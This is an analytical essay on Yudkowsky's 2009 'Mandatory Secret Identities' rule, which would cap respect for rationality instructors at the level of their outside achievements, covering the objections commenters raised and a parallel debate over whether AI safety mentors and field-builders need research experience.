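# Yudkowsky's "Mandatory Secret Identities": should teachers and mentors have achievements outside teaching?

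## What Yudkowsky proposed in 2009, and why

In *Mandatory Secret Identities* (2009), a short post on the website LessWrong, the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that nobody should respect a rationality instructor more than they would respect the same person without the teaching. On LessWrong, "rationality" means skill at forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that reach one's goals, and a rationality instructor teaches general methods for both. Under Yudkowsky's rule, every instructor would need some achievement outside teaching, which he jokingly called a "secret identity". The same issue comes up in AI safety, where some people mentor, teach or recruit researchers while doing little research of their own, though few writers there cite the 2009 post.

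Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog in early March 2009 and stocked it with essays he had written for an earlier blog, Overcoming Bias. The post of 8 April was part of his essay sequence *The Craft and the Community* (2009), about how to build groups that could improve human rationality the way other groups improve a craft or a science. In his index to the sequence, he described it more as "a list of action items and warnings" for anyone who might try this than as a finished recipe.

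Yudkowsky hoped people would try something like a martial arts school for rationality. In *A Sense That More Is Possible* (2009), published the previous month, he asked why there are martial arts schools but no "rationality dojos" (a dojo is a martial arts training hall). He answered partly that few people believe thinking can be trained as hard as fighting, and partly that a fighter can easily tell when a punch has landed, while nobody has a good way of telling whether a course in rationality has worked. In the experiments he knew of, students practised a technique for an hour and were tested two weeks later. He wanted someone to split students evenly between two versions of a three-month summer programme and survey them all five years later.

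The secret identities post was therefore a precaution about schools nobody had founded yet. Yudkowsky told a commenter that he could not spare the attention to set one up, but he had heard others discussing it, so it was worth "placing some Go stones around it". In the board game Go, a player can place a stone early to block a line of play that has not started.

### The student who wants only to teach

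Yudkowsky took a warning from martial arts as well as a model. He suspected that a sufficiently dedicated student ends up dreaming of becoming a teacher with their own dojo. He illustrated the problem with a student who takes a class in literary criticism, falls in love with it, and longs to become a famous critic like the professor, but never writes anything. He added that writers tend to look down on critics' understanding of the art for just this reason.

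He borrowed a second comparison from the novelist Orson Scott Card. In it, a wine critic hears a taster praise a wine's bouquet, then tells students that their wine must have a great bouquet. A student asks how to do that, and whether it has anything to do with grapes. The critic replies with disdain that grapes are for grape-growers, and says, "I teach wine."

The literature student has the wrong ambition, while the wine critic gives useless advice because the critic can identify a good result but has no idea what produces it. An instructor who tells students to "notice when you are fooling yourself", but has never had to do so with money or a reputation at stake, may be in the critic's position without knowing it.

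Yudkowsky concluded that no student should take up rationality in order to become an instructor. Teaching, he wrote, is something to do "on Sundays, or full-time after you retire". The post opens with a quotation from Jeffreyssai, a teacher in Yudkowsky's fiction, who takes pride in how much his former pupils have gone on to do and adds that he does not mean "high rank in the Bayesian Conspiracy". The Conspiracy is a secret order of rationalists in the same stories, and in the post Yudkowsky playfully used its name for the community he hoped to see.

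### The minimum rule

Yudkowsky wrote his rule as a formula. Let *T* stand for the respect that someone's teaching of rationality would earn with no rule in force, and *O* for the respect that the person would earn without teaching rationality at all. The respect *R* that one may give the person as an instructor is then the smaller of the two:

*R* = min(*T*, *O*)

Suppose that both kinds of respect run from 0 to 10. An instructor whose teaching merits 9 and whose outside achievement merits 4 gets 4, so a superb teacher with a modest career loses five points. An instructor whose teaching merits 3 and whose outside achievement merits 9 still gets 3, because outside achievement only limits the respect an instructor can get for teaching and never adds to it.

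Yudkowsky illustrated this with Newton and Pierre-Simon Laplace. Newton was more famous, but he was a Christian, which Yudkowsky, an atheist, counted against him as a guide to clear thinking in general. Laplace was also a great mathematician and astronomer, and when Napoleon asked why his books on celestial mechanics did not mention God, he is supposed to have answered that he had no need of that hypothesis. Yudkowsky would therefore rank Laplace well above Newton as a rationality instructor. To use invented numbers, if Newton gets 10 for achievement and 3 for teaching, his score is 3, and if Laplace gets 9 and 8, his score is 8. Achievement doesn't limit either score, so the difference comes entirely from *T*. Yudkowsky called the ability to understand rationality across subjects and explain it to others "an additional discipline on top of domain-specific life success".

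The formula matters more for the incentive it gives teachers to achieve something outside teaching. An instructor with 9 for teaching and 4 for outside achievement still gets 4 after becoming a perfect 10 as a teacher, but gets 5 after gaining one more point of outside achievement. A student who plans only to teach has an *O* close to zero, and so an *R* close to zero, however good the lessons become. Yudkowsky's use of the minimum therefore rules out teaching alone as a route to admiration, whereas an average would give a flawless teacher with no other achievement a 5.

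### What counts as an outside achievement

The formula requires both kinds of respect to be measured on a single scale, which Yudkowsky did not supply. He declined to specify what deserves respect because he thought a creative person may have good reason to depart from any criterion he wrote down. He did say that work counts if outsiders actually find it impressive, however much rationality goes into it. An experimental psychologist who writes good papers on biases passes, and so does a successful trader who uses Bayesian algorithms (methods that revise probabilities as evidence comes in). Even the author of a popular book on atheism passes if the book sells well, because writing books that sell is another difficult skill.

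An outside achievement has to take far more effort than a formality, and people with no stake in the school have to value it. Putting probability equations on a blackboard does not count, and neither does anything that people would admire only if they were already looking for reasons to praise the instructor. Anything the community could turn into a token requirement is also excluded. If a school asked each instructor for one published article or one side project, for example, every instructor would soon have one, and the rule would no longer distinguish between them.

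Yudkowsky set the bar fairly low all the same. His examples of people who clear it include

- a mathematics professor at a small university who has published a few original proofs;
- a day trader who did well, retired after five years and took up organic farming;
- an entrepreneur who lived through three failed startups and went back to an ordinary job as a senior programmer.

He wrote that most people go through their whole lives without being that interesting. He thought his readers were likely to forget this because the news reports mainly on the exceptional. As a test, he told them that they live in an elite bubble if more than 0.25% of the people in their world seem to have PhDs, his figure for the general population. A school that wanted instructors who were newsworthy, master rationalists and good teachers would find almost nobody. He told readers not to demand another Robin Hanson,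 the economist who had written alongside him on Overcoming Bias.

In the comments, Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote that she was planning a Saturday group for mathematically gifted schoolchildren and wondered whether a stranger would think she met the standard. She listed a record of teaching mathematics well, degrees in mathematics and "great books", and two or three years of scientific research. Yudkowsky replied that these were the kind of credentials one shows to a sceptical HR department, and that she had a secret identity. He did not say what qualified her, but his answer is consistent with a standard that an able person in their twenties could meet.

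The name puzzled people. In superhero comics, the secret identity is the hero's ordinary life, such as a newspaper job, and the hero hides it. An instructor's outside achievement has to be public, or students could not take it into account. One commenter asked what the word "secret" was for, and it added almost nothing. Yudkowsky explained that he had considered "Mandatory Alternate Lives", but that nobody would recognise the phrase, so he had used "secret identity" in an obviously inappropriate way. Another commenter suggested "day job", and Yudkowsky used that term alongside "secret identity" in the later book version of *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, the essay that concluded the sequence.

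### Four reasons for the rule

Yudkowsky never listed his reasons separately. They are spread across the post, his replies to commenters and neighbouring essays, and some support a stricter rule than others.

Yudkowsky argued most explicitly that the rule would change what students aspire to. His examples of the martial arts student and the literary critic both support this argument, and the formula follows directly from it. Students imitate the people they admire, so if every admired instructor has made a name outside teaching, students can see that this is the way to be admired. When Salamon guessed that he mainly wanted to get away from handed-down lineages of authority, he replied that the rule was more an attempt to "make sure that people write instead of just doing literary criticism". The rule could change students' ambitions in this way even if achievers were slightly worse teachers.

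Yudkowsky closed the post by asking whether it would not be healthier if all instructors had "real-world anecdotes to tell of using their knowledge" and students knew that they could not make a career of teaching alone. The anecdotes are a separate benefit. They can make general advice about thinking concrete. For example, a founder whose startup failed can say which belief she held on to for too long and what happened as a result. Yudkowsky asserted this benefit without arguing for it. The post contains no such anecdote and no evidence that students learn more from instructors who have them. The benefit also supports only a weaker requirement than his rule, because an instructor could collect plenty of anecdotes in an undistinguished career without earning anybody's respect.

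Yudkowsky only hints in the post at a third idea, that outside work tests the teaching against the world, when he demands that outsiders be impressed. He had come closer to stating it in March, in *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* (2009), where he described a "reputational" test. In this test, a martial arts master occasionally fights the masters of other schools and does not lose too often, so students know the master's standing rests on more than charisma and good stories. An outside achievement can test an instructor in the same way. When LessWrong republished his old posts in 2013, a reader made the same point under *[SEQ RERUN] Mandatory Secret Identities*, that a teacher who impresses a thousand students has proved only an ability to impress students.

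This is a crude test. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his index that a reputational test, such as running a hedge fund, cannot show exactly what caused the success. A mathematician's proofs may owe everything to talent and nothing to the methods taught on Sunday. The duel also tests only the master. To find out whether the students had learned to fight, Yudkowsky wanted proper experiments comparing training methods.

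Two weeks later, in *Go Forth and Create the Art!* (23 April 2009), he made this third reason his main argument. He conceded that readers had rejected the secret identities version and tried "leave the house" instead. He wrote that he had developed his own techniques while working on something else, AI, and suspected that nobody could develop the rest by sitting and thinking about how to think, though he acknowledged that he might be generalising too far from his own history. The new version has no formula or cap on respect. In it, he asks people to take on hard problems in the world and then report back on what they learned.

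The remaining reason hardly appears in the post. A commenter asked why Yudkowsky was panicking about a surplus of teachers who did not yet exist. He replied that he wanted to be able to vanish into a basement for five years and not find "armies of deranged Objectivists" when he came out. Objectivism is the philosophy of the novelist Ayn Rand, who praised reason and individual judgement but, in Yudkowsky's account, ended up casting out anyone who contradicted her. He had told that story in *Guardians of Ayn Rand* (2007), noting that the Ayn Rand Institute itself calls Objectivism a closed system because Rand's works define it and she is dead, so anyone who disagrees with those works on any point cannot be an Objectivist. He took the story as proof that praising rationality does not protect a group from becoming a cult.

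Yudkowsky thought a new movement is most exposed while it has no way to measure success, and he expected that stage to last at least several years. His example in *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* (2009) was psychotherapy. Drawing on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, he wrote that experiments had found no discernible difference between its many schools, and that therapists had therefore won prestige by founding a school and gathering adherents. (He later added that he had heard of better evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy.) He had also heard of a martial arts master who believed he could strike people with *ki*, a supposed life energy. The master's own students fell over, but a sceptic who fought him beat him badly. *Rationality Verification*, a wiki entry edited by Yudkowsky and Ravid, uses the same two fields to warn about schools without strong means of checking their results.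 A later article in Asterisk, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, suggests the worry was plausible, since several interviewees described Yudkowsky's essays as raw material for a cult.

The minimum rule may not help against this as clearly as Yudkowsky's remark implies. Rand wrote novels that many people bought and admired. By a standard that admits someone who wrote a popular book on atheism, she had an excellent secret identity, so the rule would not have reduced her authority. It would have limited followers whose standing came only from teaching her ideas. That may still be useful, as a commenter in the same thread remarked that the disciples founders anoint are generally the ones who start things going subtly wrong.

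## Objections to the rule, and Yudkowsky's replies

Readers of *Mandatory Secret Identities* objected to it almost immediately. In the comments, Yudkowsky wondered whether the idea had shocked people because they were all planning to become rationality instructors, then conceded that "it might really be that stupid". Most of those who replied had no such plan. One who did, MBlume, intended to work as an experimental physicist first to have something concrete to teach from, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was asking for. The critics mainly thought he should judge teachers by their students instead of their outside achievements, because a teacher's job is to produce capable students.

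### John and Mary

One commenter imagined a city with two rationality instructors. John is a world-famous physicist, businessman and writer. Mary has done nothing notable except teach, but her students do much better in their careers than John's. They also beat John's students whenever the two schools compete, whether in debates or in calibration tests (which check, for example, whether things a person calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time). The commenter asked whether it wouldn't be irrational to study with John. The commenter was apparently Scott Alexander, who wrote on LessWrong as Yvain and later became known for the blog Slate Star Codex. Another reader in the thread credits "Yvain and others" with the view that there are better ways to judge a teacher.

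Under the minimum rule, Mary scores close to zero whatever her students do. Alexander also doubted that anyone could obey the rule, because he had no access to his own "respect function". If Yudkowsky confessed that he had never really worked on AI and lived in his parents' basement, would his readers have to deny that they had learned anything from him?

Yudkowsky replied that reality doesn't work like this, which was "in a sense the whole point". He meant that someone who had never done anything difficult would probably not have had those things to teach. But he conceded that if the community ever got outside standards like the ones in Alexander's example, it could drop the secret identity requirement, so long as most good students did not still want to become instructors. A teacher whose students wanted that, he added, would do badly anyway on a measure of what students accomplish. He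 still suspected that instructors with secret identities would be better.

This makes the rule a stopgap that can be useful only until there are good measures of students' progress. If Yudkowsky's suspicion is right, those measures will show that the achievers teach better, and no cap on respect will be needed. If it is wrong, the cap sends students to worse teachers.

### Choosing a teacher before the results are in

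A commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion thought his argument for it was defective and offered another. The commenter argued that the real test of a teacher is what their students go on to do, but this takes years to find out, and a new student has to choose now. The teacher's own achievements can stand in for those results. So can students' exam passes, and people can check how reliable these are by seeing whether those who pass go on to do well. Rationality schools in 2009 had neither alumni nor exams, so prospective students had little to go by except the teacher's own achievements.

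I think this is the best defence of outside achievement in the thread, but it doesn't support a permanent cap. Evidence of this kind should count for less as better evidence becomes available, but under the minimum rule, Mary's hundredth successful student earns her no more respect than the first.

Judging teachers by their successful students is also harder than Alexander's example suggests. Another commenter pointed out that a teacher with a great reputation attracts promising students, who would have done better than most people anyway, so one has to estimate how they would have done without the teaching. Mary's record is convincing only if her students and John's started out much alike. Someone else proposed comparing teachers whose students were equally talented at the start, or asking successful people who had several teachers how much they owed to each.

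One critic wanted to stop relying on stand-ins and "focus on developing tests". If tests existed, students should pick the teachers who raised scores. If nobody could develop any, the critic did not see how anyone could have evidence that a particular person taught rationality well. The critic thought practical success was nearly as bad a guide as IQ or wealth. Yudkowsky wanted tests too, but he did not answer this comment in the thread. The objection is a serious problem for his formula, which needs a value for *T*, the respect the teaching merits. Without tests, people can only guess at *T*, and they will be tempted to go by outside achievement alone. That would rank Newton above Laplace as a rationality instructor, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

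### Nadia Boulanger

A commenter offered a real person much like the invented Mary. Nadia Boulanger was a French musician whose own work was unimpressive beside that of her students and peers, yet composers and historians regard her as one of the greatest music teachers ever. Aaron Copland studied with her, and Philip Glass called her the decisive influence on him. Another reader said that when Astor Piazzolla was trying to be a classical composer, Boulanger told him that his classical music was lifeless and that his tangos had the fire. The first commenter proposed that a teacher should get some of the respect her students have earned, to the extent that they credit her with their success.

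Readers tried to work out what Boulanger could teach that she could not use herself. Perhaps she got students to practise well, or drilled them in fundamentals. She may also have known more than she could put into practice, like a five-foot-tall basketball fan who understands the game better than many professionals. If so, she was nothing like the wine critic in Yudkowsky's post. But she had a large advantage over a rationality instructor, because she could hear a student's next piece and find out whether her advice had worked. An instructor who teaches people to make better decisions may never learn how those decisions turned out.

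Yudkowsky replied that he had been thinking about "a clause for respecting teachers with great students", which would still give people the right incentives. He never wrote the clause out. The simplest version would let the students' achievements count in place of the teacher's own. If *S* is the respect a teacher earns through what students have done outside teaching, the rule becomes

*R* = min(*T*, max(*O*, *S*))

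If we give Boulanger invented scores of 10 for teaching, 3 for composing and 9 for her students' music, the clause raises her overall score from 3 to 9. Mary gains in the same way. A school that produced only instructors would still earn its founder no respect, so the clause keeps most of what Yudkowsky wanted. But accepting it means giving up the claim that every instructor must have a secret identity, and I don't see how the rule can stay strict without that claim.

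### How much success tells us about rationality

Within a day of the post, Alexander published a longer reply, *Extreme Rationality* (2009), saying he had "finally snapped" on reading it. The reply concerned formal training in LessWrong's techniques, beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He guessed that the correlation between this kind of rationality and success in life was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field like finance. If so, a great rationality instructor could easily have an ordinary career.

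Alexander more or less admitted that his evidence was thin. When Vladimir Nesov had asked LessWrong readers how the training had helped them, only a handful answered, and few of the benefits they listed were practical. Alexander also saw no sign that successful people in history had tended to study formal rationality, or that the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who taught an earlier system for clearer thinking, had produced an unusual number of geniuses. He thought weak willpower held most people back more than bad reasoning did, and that looks, social skills and luck also mattered.

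Even so, suppose that the correlation is 0.1 and that rationality and success both follow bell curves. Of people two standard deviations above average in rationality, or roughly the top 2%, about 14% would be in the top tenth for success, compared with 10% of everybody. A school that applied the rule by hiring only from that top tenth would turn away about six in seven of these excellent reasoners. If the correlation were 0.5, far higher than Alexander's guess, it would still turn away more than 60%.

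Alexander softened his view in the comments. He decided he had set too high a standard for what counted as formal rationality, since the doctors who developed evidence-based medicine had used such methods successfully. He predicted that classes in applied statistics and cognitive biases could improve performance in some fields by 10–20%. But he still objected to the rule. If Yudkowsky had gone into medicine, Alexander wrote, he might have been a mediocre doctor, and then nobody would be "allowed" to respect his work on rationality.

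These objections make outside achievement a less reliable sign of a good instructor, but they do not address Yudkowsky's main reason for the rule, which is its effect on students' ambitions. Anyone who supports the rule for that reason has to accept that it would exclude many good teachers.

### The cost of part-time teachers

One commenter answered the post with "No" and accused Yudkowsky of wasting talent in two ways. Instructors would have no reason to improve their teaching beyond the level of their other achievements, and they would have to spend most of their time on those achievements. Rationality teaching would largely lose anyone who was better at it than at anything else. The commenter wrote that there was surely a way to avoid throwing out the baby with the bathwater. Yudkowsky apparently replied that this was "some pretty scary bathwater" and asked for suggestions.

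One commenter replied that the problem the rule addresses arises mainly in subjects with little use outside the classroom, and that most people who study engineering do not dream of teaching it. The commenter also did not want to copy universities, having seen good researchers teach horribly and administrators refuse tenure to an excellent teacher because of weak research. Yudkowsky called this a fair point, but said it depended on a field starting out healthy.

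I find the engineering comparison persuasive. If rationality training helps people in other careers, most students will want those careers even without the rule. If it doesn't, a school full of would-be instructors is a symptom of that, and limiting the respect they get won't make the training more useful.

A reader called marc argued for a division of labour like the one in science, where a research community weeds out wrong ideas and trains the teachers. The best communicators can then teach while the best researchers do research. Marc asked whether Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, had just never seen experts teach badly. Yudkowsky replied that this was "entirely possible", but that the textbooks and papers he had found most powerful were usually not by people who only taught. He admitted that he had not been looking for exceptions and should. His evidence is about authors, and someone who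 writes an excellent textbook can still be bad at teaching a class.

Another critic worried about the number of teachers, arguing that training teachers is the fastest way to spread a new idea and that even an established subject has to replace the teachers it loses. If each teacher has 50 students over a career, one of those students must become a teacher to keep the number of teachers steady, and if two do, the number doubles every generation. The critic could see the harm in every student wanting to teach, but saw none in some students wanting to.

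Yudkowsky appears to have replied that most ideas that spread exponentially do not stay sane. He argued that friends could safely pass around copies of a book, because the book would not change, but that schools needed more care and time. Founders could also look for students who had already done something interesting and train them to teach. The critic accepted a slower start but could not think of a sane idea that had become insane by growing fast, and Yudkowsky gave no example.

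The same critic objected that "the intersection of two very rare categories of people is nobody". Yudkowsky had tried to preempt this by setting a low bar for outside achievement. The critic's next objection was stronger, that Yudkowsky had argued only days earlier that trained professionals do much better work than volunteers. That is hard to reconcile with leaving teaching to people who do it on Sundays.

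An aikido student said that martial arts get by without many masters. The head of an average dojo is a fairly normal person who is expert but not elite, and famous practitioners travel around giving seminars. Marc similarly suggested that accomplished people give lectures on how rationality had helped them in their professions. Students would get real-world stories and people to look up to, and the regular instructor could concentrate on teaching. The rule has considerable drawbacks, and this arrangement seems to me the way to get most of its benefits with the fewest of them.

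### Michael Howard's softer formula

Michael Howard tried to keep a penalty for neglecting the outside world while getting rid of the hard cap. His first attempt contained a slip, and MBlume pointed out that it always reduced to *T*. The corrected version was

*R* = min(*T*, √(*T* × *O*))

The square root of the product is the geometric mean of the two scores. It lies between them and is zero if either is zero. An instructor who scores 9 for teaching and 4 for outside achievement gets √36, or 6, where the minimum rule gives 4. When outside achievement is at least as high as teaching, both formulas give *T*. The scores below are invented.

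| Instructor | Teaching (*T*) | Outside achievement (*O*) | Minimum rule | Howard's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb teacher, modest career | 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The same person after improving as a teacher | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6.3 |
| The same person after achieving more outside | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| John | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Mary | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Perfect teacher, no other achievement | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

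Better teaching now raises the score, though an extra point of outside achievement still raises it about twice as much. The superb teacher with a modest career also now scores higher than John, so the formula partly answers the complaint about wasted talent. But Mary still scores lower than John, and the perfect teacher with no other achievement still scores zero. Howard intended this, since he wanted people to "still get wiped for neglecting the real world". Anyone who thinks Mary is the better teacher has to rely on the clause about students instead.

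Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had never explained what his formula was supposed to maximise. Howard's version has the same problem. A single score cannot work well both for a student choosing a school, who wants to know who teaches best, and for a community that worries about its members' ambitions and wants to discourage careers spent only in teaching.

### Whether Jaynes and Yudkowsky would pass

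The commenter outlawpoet objected that the rule would exclude E. T. Jaynes, an American physicist who wrote about probability as a form of logic. Outlawpoet could find only one unrelated work by Jaynes, a model in atomic physics. Another reader protested that Jaynes was a polymath whom oil companies had paid well to teach them how to predict where to drill. A third, saturn, wanted to distinguish instructors from theorists and said that "a significant original intellectual advance" was a real accomplishment in itself.

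Jaynes should pass easily, because physicists still use that model to describe how an atom interacts with light. It bothers me that an admirer looked him up and concluded that he might fail. Saturn's amendment is reasonable, but it needs a limit. If a school's own members may decide which theories of rationality are important advances, they can credit anyone they already admire with a secret identity. Yudkowsky's requirement that outsiders be impressed would have to apply to theories too.

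One reader of *Mandatory Secret Identities* applied the rule to Yudkowsky himself, and had seen no proof that he had done anything of value except teach rationality. He had no PhD and no academic papers that the reader could find, and his employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sold nothing. The reader thought he would make "an amazing university professor". Others replied that he had a long article in an edited volume, and that being a theorist should count as a day job.

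Another reader admitted that only the quality of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality made them suspect that he and the institute were doing anything worthwhile. This reader was inferring outside achievement from teaching, which is the reverse of what the rule requires. None of this refutes the rule, since a teacher can propose a good standard and fail to meet it. But if Yudkowsky's own readers could not agree on whether he met it, they were unlikely to do better at judging an unknown instructor.

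### A norm for students instead

LessWrong's 2013 repeat of the post, *[SEQ RERUN] Mandatory Secret Identities*, opened with a summary from the site's wiki that described the original as "not well-received". According to the summary, Yudkowsky had meant that students should eventually try out what they had learned away from the school, and that the best of them should want more than a dojo of their own. This version drops the formula and any requirement on instructors. Mary and Boulanger don't count against it, since both sent their students out to do other things.

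One reader in the 2013 discussion suggested respecting people separately for training others in rationality and for using it in life. Another brought up Robert Kiyosaki, who got rich from books about getting rich. His success shows that he is good at writing and selling such books, but not that his advice makes sense. The same doubt applies to the popular author on atheism whom Yudkowsky was willing to accept. Separating the two kinds of respect would resolve the doubt about both authors and be fair to Mary. But students could still admire Mary as a teacher and want to become her, which was what Yudkowsky most hoped to prevent.

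A norm for students still needs a way to check that they follow it. One commenter on the original post asked why anybody needed a secret identity if they already had "something to protect", Yudkowsky's phrase for a goal outside rationality that makes a person want to think well. Nick Tarleton answered that people easily believe an outside goal drives them when they are mostly driven by their self-image. DaFranker imagined a student whose goal was to spread rationality throughout the world, and who concluded that the best way was to open a dojo. Asking what students have done outside the dojo is safer than asking about their motives.

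## The dispute in AI safety: must mentors, instructors and field-builders do research?

AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, now has something like the schools that Yudkowsky imagined for rationality. Several organisations employ full-time staff to run introductory courses, bootcamps and research fellowships for newcomers. One of the largest fellowships, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), takes about 300 people a year and places them with mentors for ten to twelve weeks. People in the field disagree about how much research the mentors, instructors and organisers should have done themselves, but they rarely mention Yudkowsky's rule.

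People who want AI safety's teachers to do research seem to have independently reached a view similar to Yudkowsky's. LessWrong lists 33 posts and comments that link to *Mandatory Secret Identities*, and none has a title about AI safety mentoring or field-building. Several concern the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs rationality workshops. When a reader asked under the post whether CFAR had adopted the requirement for its instructors, someone replied that it hadn't done so formally, but that some of the staff had impressive earlier accomplishments and at least one kept up another career while working there full-time.

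### Two readings of the norm

In Yudkowsky's proposal, instructors teach rationality and also achieve something else. A MATS mentor both teaches research and does it, so what should count as "outside" is less obvious. On one reading, the dojo is the training programme, and any work beyond it counts, including AI safety research. On the other, the dojo is the whole field of AI safety, and a mentor needs work that people with no interest in AI safety would respect.

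A mentor with ten good papers on AI safety meets the requirement on the first reading, because colleagues would respect the papers even if the mentor never took a student. The mentor may not meet it on the second reading if everyone who reads, reviews and funds the papers already belongs to the field, since none of the respect would then come from outsiders. Celia Ford, in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, writes that AI companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might have done, which leaves fewer outsiders to judge it.

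MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, is nearly the reverse case. He says in *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a BlueDot Stories podcast episode, that he trained as a quantum physicist before leaving academia. A physics doctorate is at least as good as the credentials that satisfied Yudkowsky in Anna Salamon's case. But Kidd's main contribution to AI safety has been running a programme, so he meets Yudkowsky's requirement more easily under the second reading than under the first.

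The first reading is meant to exclude teachers like the wine critic, who cannot do what the students are trying to learn. The second is meant to stop a field from admiring its own members too readily, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the Objectivists. In AI safety, the second reading has an awkward result, because a mentor who needed to impress outsiders could do it most easily by helping to make AI more powerful. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, has pointed out that machine learning jobs in industry are among the most prestigious and best paid in the world, and he holds the same industry centrally responsible for the risk from AI. The first reading is therefore more useful here, and it is the one people in the field argue about.

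### What each role requires

A mentor has to judge whether a question is worth three months of work, whether an experiment can answer it, and when to give up. Kidd himself accepts that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship, including "illegible knowledge transfer" from a scarce group of mentors. One MATS mentor recalled spending a three-month internship in 2017 sitting around and thinking about AI safety, and producing only a few blog posts. The mentor thought it had probably led to deeper thinking later, and now chooses fellows who would be happy to spend their time the same way. Someone who had only administered internships might well have judged that one a failure.

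Habryka thinks most of the MATS mentors who do good research do not necessarily know what is most important for the field.

A course instructor mostly explains other people's work, and can check the explanation against it. Asya Bergal, who funds field-building at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of Max Nadeau in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He had three weeks to learn the material before serving as a teaching assistant at a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The job led to an internship there, and he now makes technical AI safety grants. If the rule had excluded him from teaching, it would have closed his route into research. An instructor's own research matters more when students ask what to do after the course.

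Field-builders make the most expensive decisions. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by one of its staff. A bad grant can keep several people working on the wrong problem for years, far longer than the afternoon a class loses to a confused explanation. Grantmakers need to recognise a promising plan for an experiment, even though they never have to run one.

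### Skin in the game

An AI safety researcher writing on LessWrong argues that people should spend some time trying to become researchers before they try to build up the field. The researcher borrows the phrase "skin in the game" from the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for bearing the bad consequences of one's own decisions. The researcher argues that field-builders need tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, and that they can get it only by going through the setbacks themselves. On this view, they should have had a research bet fail, spent a year on something they could not explain to anyone, or tried to get a strange idea taken seriously.

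The argument is partly about who bears the consequences of mistakes. If a field-builder directs newcomers to unproductive work, the newcomers lose the time. The field-builder may never find out, and so may keep giving the same advice.

The researcher's main example is what happens after introductory courses. Some people who had taken the course run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, had the impression that taking enough courses in a row would make them researchers. They then found it very hard to get into MATS or similar programmes, and a couple gave up on AI safety altogether. Conversations with more recent participants suggested that the problem remained. In the researcher's view, people who have never worked through this uncertainty themselves cannot guide others through it.

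Much of the difficulty, though, is a shortage of places. MATS accepted 4.3% of those who began an application for summer 2025, and instructors with more publications would not have changed that. An instructor can also tell students the odds without having done any research. A researcher could add advice for the people who don't get in, such as how to choose a problem on their own and how to tell that a project is failing.

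A further argument draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In a settled science, teachers can send students down a known path. AI safety has no agreed methods, so field-builders who cannot judge research directions for themselves have to rely on established researchers, who may work at AI companies and have odd incentives about what to study. Newcomers then crowd into the same few directions. The researcher supports this with the political scientist Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. If *n* people make estimates *s*ᵢ of a true value *θ*, and their average estimate is *c*, then

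(*c* − *θ*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *θ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*s*ᵢ − *c*)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 10. If two people both guess 14, their average is off by 4. If one guesses 14 and the other 6, each is still off by 4, but their average is right.

The theorem supports the argument less than it seems to. A field does not average its research programmes into one answer. The formula also does not imply that field-builders with research experience would back more varied work, and they might favour whatever they had worked on.

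The essay advises field-builders to stop field-building, do "some weird research" for six months, and see whether things look different. It advises anyone planning an incubator to start an organisation first and run it for about a year. The researcher who wrote it praises Principles of Intelligence, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, and the Alignment of Complex Systems group, because their organisers did research and could therefore tell which research plans were good. The researcher works on similar topics, knows people at both, and admits to being "quite clearly biased" in their favour. The essay makes no firm claim about AI governance, where the researcher has less experience.

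Six months looks short by the essay's own account of research, which includes two years of work that respected colleagues cannot make sense of. A spell of research also doesn't give anyone skin in the game in Taleb's sense, because the field-builder afterwards goes back to making decisions whose bad consequences fall on other people. The requirement is also much weaker than Yudkowsky's, since a failed project satisfies it and the work doesn't have to impress anyone. It is closest to his hope that instructors would have real-world anecdotes.

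### The case for founders and field-builders

Kidd argued the opposing case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), saying that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status compared with researchers and prolific writers. He declared an obvious conflict of interest as both a founder and a field-builder, described the post as "a lot of hot takes", and listed ChatGPT as a co-author.

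Kidd's first argument is that good field-builders multiply other people's work. At MATS, applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from would-be fellows by 1.8, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 1.25. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require growth by a factor of about 1.33 to 1.78 a year. At 1.25 a year, it would become only about 6 times larger. He concluded that a shortage of training programmes and founders was the main constraint. However, the figures would look much the same if applicants were getting weaker or if there were too few good jobs for them.

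Bergal gives the simplest form of the multiplier argument. If you can persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety in the time it would take to do a little work yourself, you should probably persuade the friend. She acknowledges that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade people of similar ability. It also can't be a rule for everyone, because no one would do research if everyone recruited.

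As evidence that recruitment works, she cites a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% listed a programme or organisation funded by her team among the top four influences on their careers. She warns that the sample came partly from field-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought of her team's grantees because her team was asking. The most common answer, at 25%, was a university group. Students usually run these groups, and few of them have done much research, so the survey is some evidence that beginners can recruit well.

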